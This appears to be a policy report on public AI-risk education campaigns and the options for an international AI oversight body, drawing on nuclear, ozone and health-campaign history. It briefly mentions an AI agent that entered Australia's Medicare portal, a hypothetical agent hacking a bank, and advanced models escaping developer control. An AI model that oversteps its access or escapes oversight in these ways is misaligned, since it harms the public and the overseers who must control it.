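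Results also vary within a single topic. *Do mass media campaigns improve physical activity?* pooled nine studies that followed people over time and found that campaigns made them 53% more likely to walk enough. If 30 people in 100 would have walked enough anyway, about 46 would do so after a campaign. But the same analysis found no clear effect on whether people reached the recommended level of overall activity.

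Campaigns raise awareness more easily than they change behaviour. *The impact of mass-media campaigns on physical activity*, which covers 22 earlier reviews, found that campaigns raised awareness and usually produced modest improvements in knowledge, attitudes and intentions. A government that reports how many people remember its AI advertisements is therefore measuring the effect that campaigns achieve most easily.

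Some campaigns backfire. The US government spent nearly $1 billion on a campaign against youth drug use between 1998 and 2004. Hornik and colleagues interviewed the same young people several times and found no drop in marijuana use, and some signs that those who saw more of the advertisements became more likely to start. One possible reason is that the advertisements made drug use seem common. A school campaign against sexual deepfakes could make the same mistake if it told pupils that everybody is making them.

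### Publicity combined with enforcement

Seat belt campaigns probably did well because many of them warned drivers about fines, which deter only drivers who expect them. In May 2002, ten US states combined intensive police checks with heavy paid advertising under the slogan "Click It or Ticket". Solomon, Ulmer and Preusser found that belt use there rose by 8.6 percentage points in about four weeks, from 68.5% to 77.1%. It rose by 2.7 points in four states that bought limited advertising and by 0.5 points in four that bought none. The states were not assigned to these groups at random, and their police may not have worked equally hard, so advertising may not explain the whole difference.

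*Proactive prevention* found that health campaigns had inconsistent effects, and it likewise suggests combining publicity with changes in policy. A campaign about AI could do this with the EU's ban on AI systems that create non-consensual intimate images, which took effect on 2 December 2026, by telling victims that the ban exists and where to complain. Ordinary people could take no similar step if an advanced model escaped its developer's control.

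### How long people remember

In 2020 Guess and colleagues tested a short list of Facebook tips for spotting false news. The tips made Americans 26.5% better at telling mainstream headlines from false ones, and educated Indians who took the survey online 17.5% better. They had no effect on people in a largely rural part of northern India. Only the American improvement was still measurable several weeks later.

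Another approach, inoculation, shows people a weakened example of a manipulative technique, such as a false choice between two options, before they meet the real thing. Roozenbeek and colleagues ran short inoculation videos as YouTube advertisements. Within a day, viewers were about five percentage points better at recognising the technique. In five later experiments with 11,759 people, Maertens and colleagues found that texts and videos could still work after a month, that the effect of games faded faster, and that reminders helped people remember what they had learned.

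The effects of lessons on fraud may last somewhat longer. Burke and colleagues found that short online lessons made Americans less susceptible to investment fraud for at least three months, and possibly six if they got a reminder after three. Even in health, researchers seldom track effects for long. *Systematic review of mass media interventions designed to improve public recognition* covered ten studies of stroke campaigns, and the longest follow-up after a campaign aimed at the public was six months.

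A single burst of advertising is unlikely to protect people for years, and advice about AI can also go out of date. In 2024, Diel and colleagues combined 56 papers on deepfakes and found that people recognised them about 55% of the time, barely better than chance. Training and other aids raised this to about 65%, but largely on fakes that are now several years old. Telling people to look for odd hands or blinking is poor advice if the next model fixes both, but calling back on a known number works however good the fake is.

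### What governments teach about AI

Several governments now offer free courses, which mostly serve general AI literacy.

| Programme | Length | Reach | Completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elements of AI, Finland | 30 to 60 hours | More than 2 million registered worldwide | 15.9% of those enrolled through the EU scheme, by 2021 |
| YUVA AI for All, India | About 4.5 hours | About 130,000 enrolments | About 80,000 |
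| SOAR, India | Four courses | About 230,000 enrolments | 13% certified |
| SkillsFuture AI courses, Singapore | About 1,600 courses | More than 105,000 people in 2025 | Not reported with the enrolment figure |

Finland's course is the oldest of these. The University of Helsinki and a Finnish company created it in 2018. According to Aschemann's *Open Online Course Elements of AI*, about 40% of participants are women and a quarter are over 45, so the course has reached well beyond young programmers.

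Finland then offered the course to the rest of the EU, hoping to train 1% of EU citizens, or about 4.5 million people. According to Finnish government figures reported by The Nomad Today, 244,902 people enrolled and 15.9% of them, about 39,000, finished. These totals apparently leave out Finland, where about 2% of the population had completed the course. FCAI's *Elements of AI online course now available in 21 EU countries* gives completion rates of 15% to 19% for the best of the newly added countries. A good free course can evidently spread across borders, but only a small minority of the people who enroll will finish one that takes 30 hours.

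India's shorter course has a much higher completion rate but is still far from its targets. India's Press Information Bureau (2026) announced a goal of one million learners within a year, in 11 languages, and another Press Information Bureau document gives a wider target of 10 million. Construction World's *IndiaAI Mission Expands AI Tools Courses and Compute Capacity* reports government figures of about 130,000 enrolments and 80,000 completions. According to TelecomLive's *Only 13% of 2.3 lakh enrolled learners in govt’s AI courses certified*, officials called the 13% certification rate for the separate SOAR courses normal for free online learning.

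Singapore has many programmes rather than one. It sets no target for how many workers should take AI training, according to Tech Edition's *Singapore sees strong uptake in AI training*. Besides training for work, it has deepfake workshops for older people, a toolkit for parents and, since July 2026, a year-long reading initiative to help people tell facts from AI-generated falsehoods, as Berita Harian's *Inisiatif membaca buat warga S’pura asah minda nilai AI* (2026) reports. Chew, Soon and Kaur (2026), in *Unified AI Literacy Framework for Singapore*, found these efforts fragmented. They credit the programmes with progress on information literacy and safety but find coverage of other skills, such as problem-solving and using AI at work, uneven.

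Some programmes are closer to promotion than to education about risk. Malaysia is offering free AI subscriptions to 100,000 people aged 18 to 30 in order to create an "AI Nation", according to The Star's *Govt to offer free AI subscriptions for 100,000 youths, says PM* (2026). People may learn some of AI's weaknesses by using it, but a subscription by itself includes no instruction on recognising scams.

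### What nobody has measured

There is no good evidence yet that a national AI campaign has reduced fraud, protected people from harmful chatbots or improved their judgement of AI policy. The figures above count enrolments, completions and certificates, not these outcomes. Test scores alone are also weak evidence. In the Indian state of Uttar Pradesh, 50,000 students scored an average of 70.41 after an AI course, according to Hindustan Times' *Uttar Pradesh govt's ‘AI for All’ course* (2026). There was no test beforehand or comparison group, so the score doesn't show how much they learned from the course.

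Statistics on harm can mislead too. Chew and colleagues report that American losses from what they call AI-enabled elder fraud rose from $840 million in 2019 to $4.9 billion in 2024. But these figures are the FBI's totals for all internet crime that people over 60 reported, so they do not show how much of the increase was due to AI.

A government could get better evidence cheaply by introducing a campaign in stages. It could choose 100 districts at random to start now and another 100 to start six months later, then compare scam losses between the two groups. It would need to survey households as well as count police reports, because a good campaign may persuade more victims to report fraud, which would make it appear to rise.

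### The weaker literacy duty in the EU

The EU is unusual in making AI literacy a legal duty. From February 2025, Article 4 of the AI Act required companies that provide AI systems, and organisations that use them at work, to ensure that their staff had sufficient AI literacy. Since 27 July 2026, they have only had to "take measures to support" their staff's AI literacy. The amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), adds that they need not guarantee any particular level for any individual.

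A hospital that uses AI to read scans must still train its radiologists, taking into account what they already know and which patients the system affects. But it would not break Article 4 just because one radiologist failed to understand the training. *Digital Omnibus on AI* describes this as a change from a duty of result to a duty of effort. The EU justified the change by citing the burden on smaller companies. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the European Commission had wanted to drop the direct duty, but the European Parliament insisted on keeping it in this softer form.

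The new wording is easier to comply with, but it gives employers less reason to find out whether their training works. The Commission must publish practical examples, and a board of national representatives must recommend common objectives, which could include a simple test. Article 4 covers only staff and others who operate AI on an organisation's behalf, so it doesn't help people who use chatbots in their private lives. For the wider public, the AI Act has only a recital (a non-binding explanatory passage, reproduced by Springlex), which says the board should help promote awareness of AI's benefits and risks.

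### What people already believe

Many people worry about AI without having heard much about it. In spring 2025 the Pew Research Center surveyed adults in 25 countries. In the median country, 34% were more concerned than excited about AI, 42% were equally concerned and excited, and 16% were more excited. Only 34% had heard or read a lot about it. The share who were more concerned than excited ranged from 50% in the United States to 16% in South Korea.

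Support for rules is high, at least in the United States. In a Gallup poll from the same year, 80% of Americans wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if development slowed down. Pew also found that 76% of Americans thought it very or extremely important to be able to tell AI-made content from human work, but 53% doubted they could.

These polls came before the Hugging Face and Medicare incidents, so opinion may have changed. They also give little information about which dangers people have in mind. Someone who is "concerned" may be worried about job loss, fake videos or human extinction, which call for different policies. A campaign that only raised general worry would add little.

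Better information may not change people's views on policy either. Većkalov and colleagues told people in 27 countries how strongly climate scientists agree that humans are causing climate change. This corrected misperceptions and slightly increased belief in climate change and worry about it, but did not increase support for public action. A campaign meant to help citizens judge policy would fail if they still misunderstood the finding, but not necessarily if they accepted it and disagreed about what to do.

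### What a UN-affiliated body could add

A UN-affiliated body could translate findings for countries that have few AI experts. The UN already does some public education. UNESCO launched a free AI ethics course with the online learning company Coursera in August 2026 (Hindustan Times, *UNESCO collaborates with Coursera to launch free AI ethics course*, 2026). Dickinson's *AI explained* is a short summary of the Scientific Panel's first report, written for the UN's news service.

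Dickinson's summary is easy to read and covers the main findings, but it shows how an organisation can go wrong when it simplifies science. Its headline says "the world needs to act now", although the Panel is supposed to leave policy to governments. It also lists online abuse, which is already widespread, alongside loss of control without saying that the evidence for the two is very different. Labelling each risk with a phrase such as "already happening" or "possible, but nobody can estimate how likely" would help readers a lot.

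Simple messages can damage trust if they turn out to be wrong. In March 2020 the World Health Organization posted "FACT: COVID19 is NOT airborne", and later had to accept that the virus does spread through the air. The message would have been easier to correct if the organization had stated how confident the experts were.

The body could also test messages before governments used them. To detect whether new wording raises correct answers from 50% to 55%, researchers need about 1,600 people per version, and to detect a two-point improvement they need about 10,000 per version. Few small countries would pay for this alone, but 20 could share the results after checking that the wording also worked in their languages.

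A third advantage is that the message would not come from one of the governments competing over AI. In Pew's survey, a median of 37% trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively and 27% trusted China. Pew has found that about 60% of people in a typical country view the UN favourably, though far fewer do in Israel. But a median of 55% trusted their own country to regulate AI, so many people might listen more readily to a national health service or a local teacher than to the UN. It would make sense for the UN body to supply the evidence and local institutions to deliver the message.

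Local delivery also matters because online courses don't reach people without good internet access. *Untapped aspects of mass media campaigns for changing health behaviour* attributes increased childhood immunisation and reduced tobacco use in Bangladesh to campaigns that spread health messages through broadcasters, billboards and posters.

### Alarm, propaganda and blame

Critics worry that campaigns about catastrophic risk will frighten people without doing any good. In 2015 Tannenbaum and colleagues combined 127 papers on messages that use fear and found that they generally changed attitudes, intentions and behaviour in the intended direction. The messages worked better when they also told people what they could do. This supports warnings about scams, which people can act on, more than it supports frightening people about losing control of AI, where most can do little except vote, write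 to a politician or support a group that works on the problem.

Warnings can also make people distrust true information. Hoes and colleagues ran experiments in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong and found that common measures against misinformation reduced belief in false claims but also made people more sceptical of true ones. People who have learned to suspect every video may dismiss a genuine recording of a crime. Campaigns should therefore also teach people how to confirm that something is real, and researchers should test the campaigns with both true and false items.

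The danger of propaganda is greatest where a government both promotes AI and informs people about its risks. It could exaggerate foreign AI threats, praise domestic companies, or call embarrassing footage a deepfake. A UN source would make this harder because journalists could compare the national message with the original, but a government could still choose which findings to translate.

AI companies also have an interest in what people are told about AI risk. Rwanda is bringing AI into teaching with Anthropic and the training company ALX (Whitehead 2026, *ALX, Anthropic and Rwanda Report First-Year Results of AI Learning Partnership*). Such partnerships can bring in expertise and tools that a school system could not afford, but tobacco shows why somebody else should write the lessons on risk. *Using a Marginal Structural Model to Design a Theory-Based Mass Media Campaign* reports that "Think.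 Don't Smoke", a youth campaign paid for by the cigarette maker Philip Morris, may have encouraged smoking. The rival "truth" campaign, funded by a legal settlement with tobacco companies, attacked the industry's conduct. Farrelly and colleagues estimated that "truth" accounted for about 22% of the fall in smoking among American students from 1999 to 2002, or 1.6 of the 7.3 percentage points.

Campaigns can also shift responsibility from companies to users. *A Systematic Scoping Review of Media Campaigns to Develop a Typology* notes that obesity campaigns have mostly tried to change individuals' awareness and attitudes rather than the surroundings that make people overweight, and that many failed to build support for broader policies. An AI campaign could likewise tell parents to watch their children's chatbot use without mentioning that a company designed the chatbot to keep children talking.

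Chew and colleagues answer that literacy should not replace regulation or companies' accountability for their systems. Whether a government respects that principle depends on which risks it leaves to the public. People can learn to check a suspicious call, and they will need to because criminals ignore rules for companies. But a user in a mental health crisis may be unable to remember a lesson about flattery, and no training would have helped Australians keep OpenAI's agent out of the Medicare portal.

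## How could a stronger body be created, and who opposes it?

Neither public advice nor national law provides access to another country's AI laboratories, and the Scientific Panel has no right to inspect them either. Only governments can create a body with that right. Their efforts to control nuclear energy after 1945 show what rival powers would and would not accept from such a body.

### What nuclear rivals refused and accepted

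In January 1946 the General Assembly's first resolution created a commission on atomic energy. That June the American delegate, Bernard Baruch, proposed to the commission that an international authority own or manage every dangerous stage of nuclear work, from uranium mines to the plants that make bomb material. The authority would be able to inspect anywhere, and no permanent member of the Security Council could use a veto to protect a violator. The United States would give up its bombs only once the controls were working.

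Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. States would ban the bomb, destroy all stocks within three months and work out the controls afterwards. The Soviet Union also insisted on keeping its veto.

The order mattered because only the United States had the bomb. Baruch's plan would have required the Soviet Union to open its territory and stop its own programme while the Americans were still armed, whereas Gromyko's would have required the Americans to disarm before anyone could check what the Soviet Union was building. In the last days of 1946, the commission endorsed Baruch's plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. But the Soviet Union could still block the plan in the Security Council, and it tested its own bomb in 1949.

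In a speech in December 1953, President Dwight Eisenhower made a much more modest proposal for an agency that would spread civilian nuclear technology, using material that the nuclear powers donated. The Soviet Union at first refused to discuss it without a ban on nuclear weapons, so the United States began drafting with seven friendly countries, several of them uranium producers. The Soviet Union joined the drafting group in 1956, along with India, Brazil and Czechoslovakia. A conference of 81 countries unanimously approved the IAEA's Statute that October. It took effect in July 1957, three years and seven months after Eisenhower's speech.

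| | Baruch Plan, 1946 | IAEA Statute, 1957 |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous facilities | The authority owns or manages them | States keep them |
| Inspections | Anywhere | Where a state has agreed to them |
| Veto over penalties | Abolished | Kept in the Security Council |
| Existing nuclear weapons | Destroyed in stages | Left alone |

The United States and the Soviet Union accepted an International Atomic Energy Agency that offered benefits and left their weapons and vetoes alone. But the agency could do nothing about their arsenals, which were the greatest nuclear danger at the time. An AI agency founded on the same terms might help many countries and still have no access to the leading American and Chinese laboratories.

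The history also suggests that a reluctant power may change its mind. The Soviet Union joined the talks once it was clear that others would write the rules without it. But the United States could start alone in 1954 because it had the technology that other countries wanted, and most of the governments that now want an AI body have no such technology to offer.

### Four routes to a new body

Governments could widen the Scientific Panel's mandate, negotiate a framework treaty, found an agency with its own statute, or start with a small coalition.

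| Route | Main steps | Voting rule | How long similar cases took |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wider mandate for the Scientific Panel | A UN member submits a draft resolution, governments negotiate it, and the General Assembly adopts it | A majority of those voting, or two-thirds on budgets and other important questions | 17 months from the Global Digital Compact to the Panel's appointment |
| Framework treaty | States agree on general duties, ratify them, and then negotiate protocols with specific limits | Usually consensus, otherwise two-thirds, and only states that join are bound | 7 years for ozone and 14 for climate, from the start of talks to binding limits |
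| New agency | A small group drafts a statute, a conference adopts it, and enough states ratify it | The same, plus a minimum number of ratifications | 3 years and 7 months for the IAEA |
| Coalition | Willing governments agree on rules, share staff and later seek a link to the UN | Members choose their own rule, and the General Assembly approves the link | 9 months for the first standards against money laundering |

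A General Assembly resolution is the easiest route. Abstentions do not count as votes, so the 117 to 2 vote on the Panel's members would have met either threshold, a simple majority or two-thirds. The Assembly could give the Panel a budget, a secure office to receive confidential test results, and binding rules on its members' conflicts of interest. It could also invite governments to answer the Panel's findings in writing, but it could not make a company hand over a model.

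Oweke told Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?*, that any UN member can propose a resolution at any time, as the United States and China have both done on AI. Governments therefore do not have to wait for the review of the Global Digital Compact.

**A framework treaty** lets states join before they have settled the most difficult questions. The 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer mostly committed states to research and cooperation, and the Montreal Protocol added limits on chemicals two years later. An AI convention could first require each state to have a regulator and to report serious incidents, and a later protocol could add inspections of large training runs.

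The protocol could come too late or leave out a major power. Governments signed the climate convention in 1992, but the first binding targets took effect only in 2005, without the United States. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states, opened a framework convention on AI for signature in September 2024. The United States, the United Kingdom and the EU signed it the day it opened. Its exemption for activities that protect national security made it easier for them to sign.

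**A new agency** could have its own inspectors and budget from the start, but its founders would have to decide which countries must ratify its statute. The IAEA's Statute required 18 ratifications, including at least three from among the United States, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom, France and Canada, so no single power could stop the agency from starting. A similar clause for AI would be harder to write, because only two countries dominate the field. Requiring both to ratify would let either block the agency, while requiring neither might mean it opens with no frontier laboratory to inspect.

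**A coalition** can move fastest because reluctant governments stay outside it. The Financial Action Task Force published its first recommendations in April 1990, nine months after the G7 created it. A link to the UN can take much longer. Western governments founded what is now the International Organization for Migration outside the UN in 1951, and it became a UN-related organisation only in 2016. Until it had such a link, a coalition would have a weaker claim to represent all countries.

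### What governments said in September 2026

AI came up in 128 of the 194 speeches in the General Assembly's annual debate, up from five speeches four years earlier, according to the Center on International Cooperation. Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026), a UN News story, gives a later figure of 135 leaders. Both figures show that governments are paying attention to AI, but many speakers could worry about it without wanting a new institution.

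A smaller group did ask for a stronger body. On 21 September, Finland's President Alexander Stubb and Norway's Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre published a joint appeal, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). It had the support of 22 leaders from 20 countries (President of the Republic of Finland, *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri*, 2026). The leaders want companies to test models before release and give independent evaluators enough access to judge the risks. They also ask UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI passes certain capability thresholds.

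The word "explore" in the appeal commits nobody to anything, and the appeal does not specify who would set the thresholds or pay for the institution. Still, its supporters are quite varied, including the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore and South Africa. Kenya and Kazakhstan also signed, although both have joined China's World AI Cooperation Organization.

Quadratín's *Plantean ante la ONU crear organismo internacional para supervisar la IA* (2026), a Mexican report of 22 September, lists the United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, India, Japan and South Korea as the notable absentees from the appeal's signatories. European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen signed, as did leaders of eight of the EU's 27 member states. The appeal therefore has the Commission's backing but is not a common position of all EU governments.

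France instead used its presidency of the Security Council to hold a briefing on 23 September. According to the Center on International Cooperation, it was the Council's first meeting specifically about safety risks from increasingly capable AI, including loss of human control. *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council* (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, asked states to agree never to let AI build biological weapons, to work out how to verify what models can do, and to set common standards for testing. British Foreign Secretary Ed Miliband said that the United Kingdom would seek a single set of global standards when it chairs the G20, a group of major economies, in 2027. Unlike the coalition behind the appeal, the G20 includes both the United States and China.

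White House science adviser Michael Kratsios opposed any "new global governance structure", and warned against even letting dialogue drift in that direction.

### Why Washington objects and what Beijing supports

The American government has several reasons for its position. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 claims that many international efforts promote "burdensome regulations" and are increasingly open to Chinese influence, according to *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS. The administration would rather set standards in practice by exporting American technology. In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026), Kratsios also complained that forums such as the Global Dialogue keep up a "general atmosphere of fear".

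The US has not ruled out all international cooperation on AI. Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026) reports that a senior State Department official, Jacob Helberg, was very sceptical of supranational bodies but open to working with other countries on some security threats. The US–China channel for AI incidents is consistent with that position. The US therefore seems more likely to accept a narrow technical arrangement on, say, biological weapons than an agency with general authority over AI.

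China took the opposite position in the Security Council and called for shared global governance, according to The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026). A year earlier, a Chinese vice foreign minister had told the Council that countries urgently needed a consensus on governing AI (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu Attends the Security Council's High-level Meeting* (2025)). In April 2026, a Chinese envoy called the UN the "main channel" for this work, according to Xinhua's *Envoy* (2026). The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) reports that China does not oppose international oversight within a UN framework.

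That support has required little of China so far. As long as the United States refuses, nobody will ask to inspect a Chinese laboratory, and China can present itself as the more cooperative power. It has not signed the Finnish–Norwegian appeal, which mentions verification, and it founded its own AI organisation outside the UN. Its support would be more convincing if it offered to let foreign experts examine one of its unreleased models.

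### Guterres's one-year deadline

At the summit in Bridgetown, Barbados, on 23 November, Guterres asked governments to agree on his proposed risk framework within a year and to put "independent, credible oversight" in place, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026).

None of the treaties above took effect within a year of first being proposed. If governments meet the deadline, they will almost certainly use a non-binding text, such as a General Assembly resolution or a declaration by willing states. The Global Dialogue's session in May 2027 is the obvious place to prepare one. The Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) suggested using the months before that session to turn areas of agreement into more structured proposals.

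Developing countries asked for more than safety rules. Participants in Bridgetown proposed shared regional pools of chips to guarantee every country a basic level of computing power, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). Barbadian Prime Minister Mia Mottley also wanted more rights for countries that buy AI. According to allAfrica, she agreed that a developer should pay if its agent hacked a Barbadian bank, and that her government should be able to cut off access to a model in an emergency, which she wanted to make a condition of sale. Barbados could not easily win such terms alone, but a UN body could write a standard contract for dozens of small states.

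*Finland's AI Safety Push* (Teige, 2026) reports that some governments and companies pledged in Paris on 9 November to test the most powerful models for dangerous capabilities and to share warnings of serious incidents. French President Emmanuel Macron told the Bridgetown summit that 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed his Paris Call for AI Security. A coalition is therefore forming, but it has no inspectors or permanent staff to check whether signatories keep their promises.

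### Company leaders and the next Secretary-General

In September 2026 Amodei called on AI developers to slow down until safety work and independent oversight could catch up. Stokel-Walker reports that Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, supported the idea but offered few details. The Brussels Times reports that the heads of Nvidia and Meta want to continue at full speed.

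These calls make it harder to dismiss concern about AI as hostility to the industry. They may also serve the companies' interests, since a slowdown that applied to everyone would protect the firms now in the lead. Oweke complains that AI companies keep asking governments to act together but have failed to take part in UN discussions "in any meaningful ways".

A company that wants oversight could, without waiting for a treaty, invite an international team to examine its next model before release and promise to publish the team's conclusions. Its government might object, as the US government did for a time to sharing models with Britain, but the public would then know that the government had refused.

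Guterres, the most prominent supporter of a UN role, leaves office at the end of December. The General Assembly appoints his successor on the recommendation of the Security Council, where any permanent member can veto a candidate. Someone who campaigned for an AI inspectorate would risk an American veto, so candidates have a reason to stay vague about the idea.

*A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) reports that the contest for UN Secretary-General opened in April 2026 with public hearings for four candidates. Two of the four have relevant experience. Rafael Grossi runs the IAEA and has had to negotiate with governments that refuse access. Michelle Bachelet, as UN human rights chief, oversaw a 2021 report that recommended suspending the sale and use of AI systems that pose a high risk to human rights. Other candidates, including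 Ivonne A-Baki, entered later.

The Secretary-General cannot create an agency, but who holds the office still matters. The new Secretary-General will decide how much staff time the Panel gets and whether to pursue the one-year deadline. If the Panel is kept after the coming review, he or she will also recommend its next 40 members, whose term would begin in 2029. Under Article 99 of the UN Charter, the Secretary-General can also bring threats to international peace, which could include a dangerous AI incident, before the Security Council.

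### What would it cost?

The UN is currently a poor source of money. Members ended 2025 owing a record $1.57 billion in regular dues, and the General Assembly cut the regular budget for 2026 to about $3.45 billion. A technical AI body that depended on this budget would compete for money with programmes that are already losing staff.

The body itself need not be expensive. The IAEA's regular budget is about €160,000 a year per employee, including travel and equipment. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which also sends out inspectors, has about 500 staff and a budget of roughly €80 million a year, which is the same amount per employee. On that basis, a team that could test AI models might cost about €50 million a year.

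| Item | Assumption | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | 100 people at €160,000 each | €16 million |
| Computing | 1,000 advanced chips, rented all year at €3 an hour each | €26 million |
| Secure offices and outside specialists | A rough allowance | €8 million |
| Total | | €50 million |

This is several times what the IPCC spends, because the IPCC does not pay its authors or test anything. But it is less than 2% of the UN's regular budget. If states divided it as they divide UN dues, the United States would pay 22%, or €11 million, and China about 20%, or €10 million. No least developed country would pay more than €5,000. If the United States refused to contribute, the other members could easily cover its share.

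Hiring would be harder than raising the money. AI companies pay leading researchers many times a UN salary, so €160,000 per person may be too low. National AI safety institutes could lend specialists for a year or two, as governments already do for the IAEA. Borrowed staff are cheap, but the body would have to exclude them from tests of their own country's models.

A separate treaty organisation could collect its own dues, which would protect its budget from the UN's cash shortage. It would also need a reserve in case a large member stopped paying.

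### Is the UN too slow, and is a body pointless without the United States?

The complaint about speed is justified for treaties, because even the relatively quick IAEA took three and a half years to found. It is much weaker for a body created by resolution, since governments negotiated the Panel's terms in about eight months. States can shorten the wait for a treaty by applying it provisionally while their parliaments consider it, as they did with the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, which governed much of world trade from 1948 to 1994 without formally entering into force.

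Once a body exists, how fast it works depends largely on whether its members leave technical rules to experts. Friederike Schüür of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, would also limit the UN to problems that national governments cannot handle alone. Schüür gave Stokel-Walker the example of detecting AI incidents and sharing information about them.

American opposition is a more serious problem. Axios (2025) warned that the United States might stay outside any global agreement on dealing with AI disasters. Oweke says that a stronger UN role depends on convincing the US government and its allies, which he calls "an extremely uphill task".

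The treaty banning nuclear tests shows how much a body can do without full participation. The treaty has never taken effect, partly because neither the United States nor China has ratified it, but its preparatory organisation runs more than 300 monitoring stations and detected all six North Korean nuclear tests. The comparison with AI is limited, because the United States signed the treaty and helps to pay for the stations, and because underground explosions can be detected from other countries by the shaking they cause, while unreleased AI models produce no such signal.

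Without the United States, a body could test open-weight models, collect incident reports from hospitals and banks, and set common conditions for selling AI in its members' markets. This would make it useful for dealing with harms that have reached other countries. But it could not see what American companies keep private, so it could give almost no early warning of dangers inside American laboratories.

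American policy can also change. In 2024, the United States proposed the first General Assembly resolution on AI. President Trump's term ends in January 2029, so if governments began drafting an agency's statute now and took as long as they did for the IAEA, they would finish under a different president. That is a reason to start drafting, although nobody knows what the next president will want.

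### Who would gain power, and who would carry the burden?

Critics of a global authority fear that it would put too much control over a powerful technology in a few hands. An agency that could license models might favour the companies it already knew and keep new competitors out. Governments that censor their citizens could also try to define "safe" AI as AI that does not criticise them. This fear is plausible because China's security assessments already cover political content.

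Supporters reply that control over AI is already concentrated. Guterres told the General Assembly that power was passing from governments to "a handful of private corporations and individuals" (Hendrix, 2026, *At the UN and in Washington, Leaders Clash on Approach to AI*). That is true, but it does not show that an international authority would use power better. A more convincing reply is to limit what the body may do. A body that only tests models and publishes results would leave decisions to governments and courts, unlike Baruch's authority, which would have owned the dangerous facilities. Its founders could also restrict it to named dangers, such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, and require a vote every few years to renew its mandate.

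These limits would make the body safer but weaker. It could report that a model was dangerous but could not stop the company from releasing it. States that wanted it to have the power to block releases would have to accept more of the risk that critics describe.

Poorer states worry instead about unequal treatment. When the IAEA was founded, India objected that the agency would inspect countries that needed its help, while the powers that already had nuclear technology could refuse inspection. An AI agency could create a similar imbalance if it made every government write laws, train regulators and file reports, but gave poorer states no say over the models they import.

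The agency could avoid this by putting most of the duties on states with frontier laboratories, if those states agreed. The UN also offers poorer states a voice they lack elsewhere. According to Guterres, 111 of the countries at the first Global Dialogue had never taken part in an international discussion of AI.

The Montreal Protocol gave developing countries ten extra years to meet its limits on most chemicals, and in 1990 richer members agreed to create a fund to pay for the change. China joined the following year and India in 1992. Guterres has proposed a Global Fund for AI Capacity-Building, which could serve a similar purpose if donors committed money to it before asking poorer countries to accept new duties.
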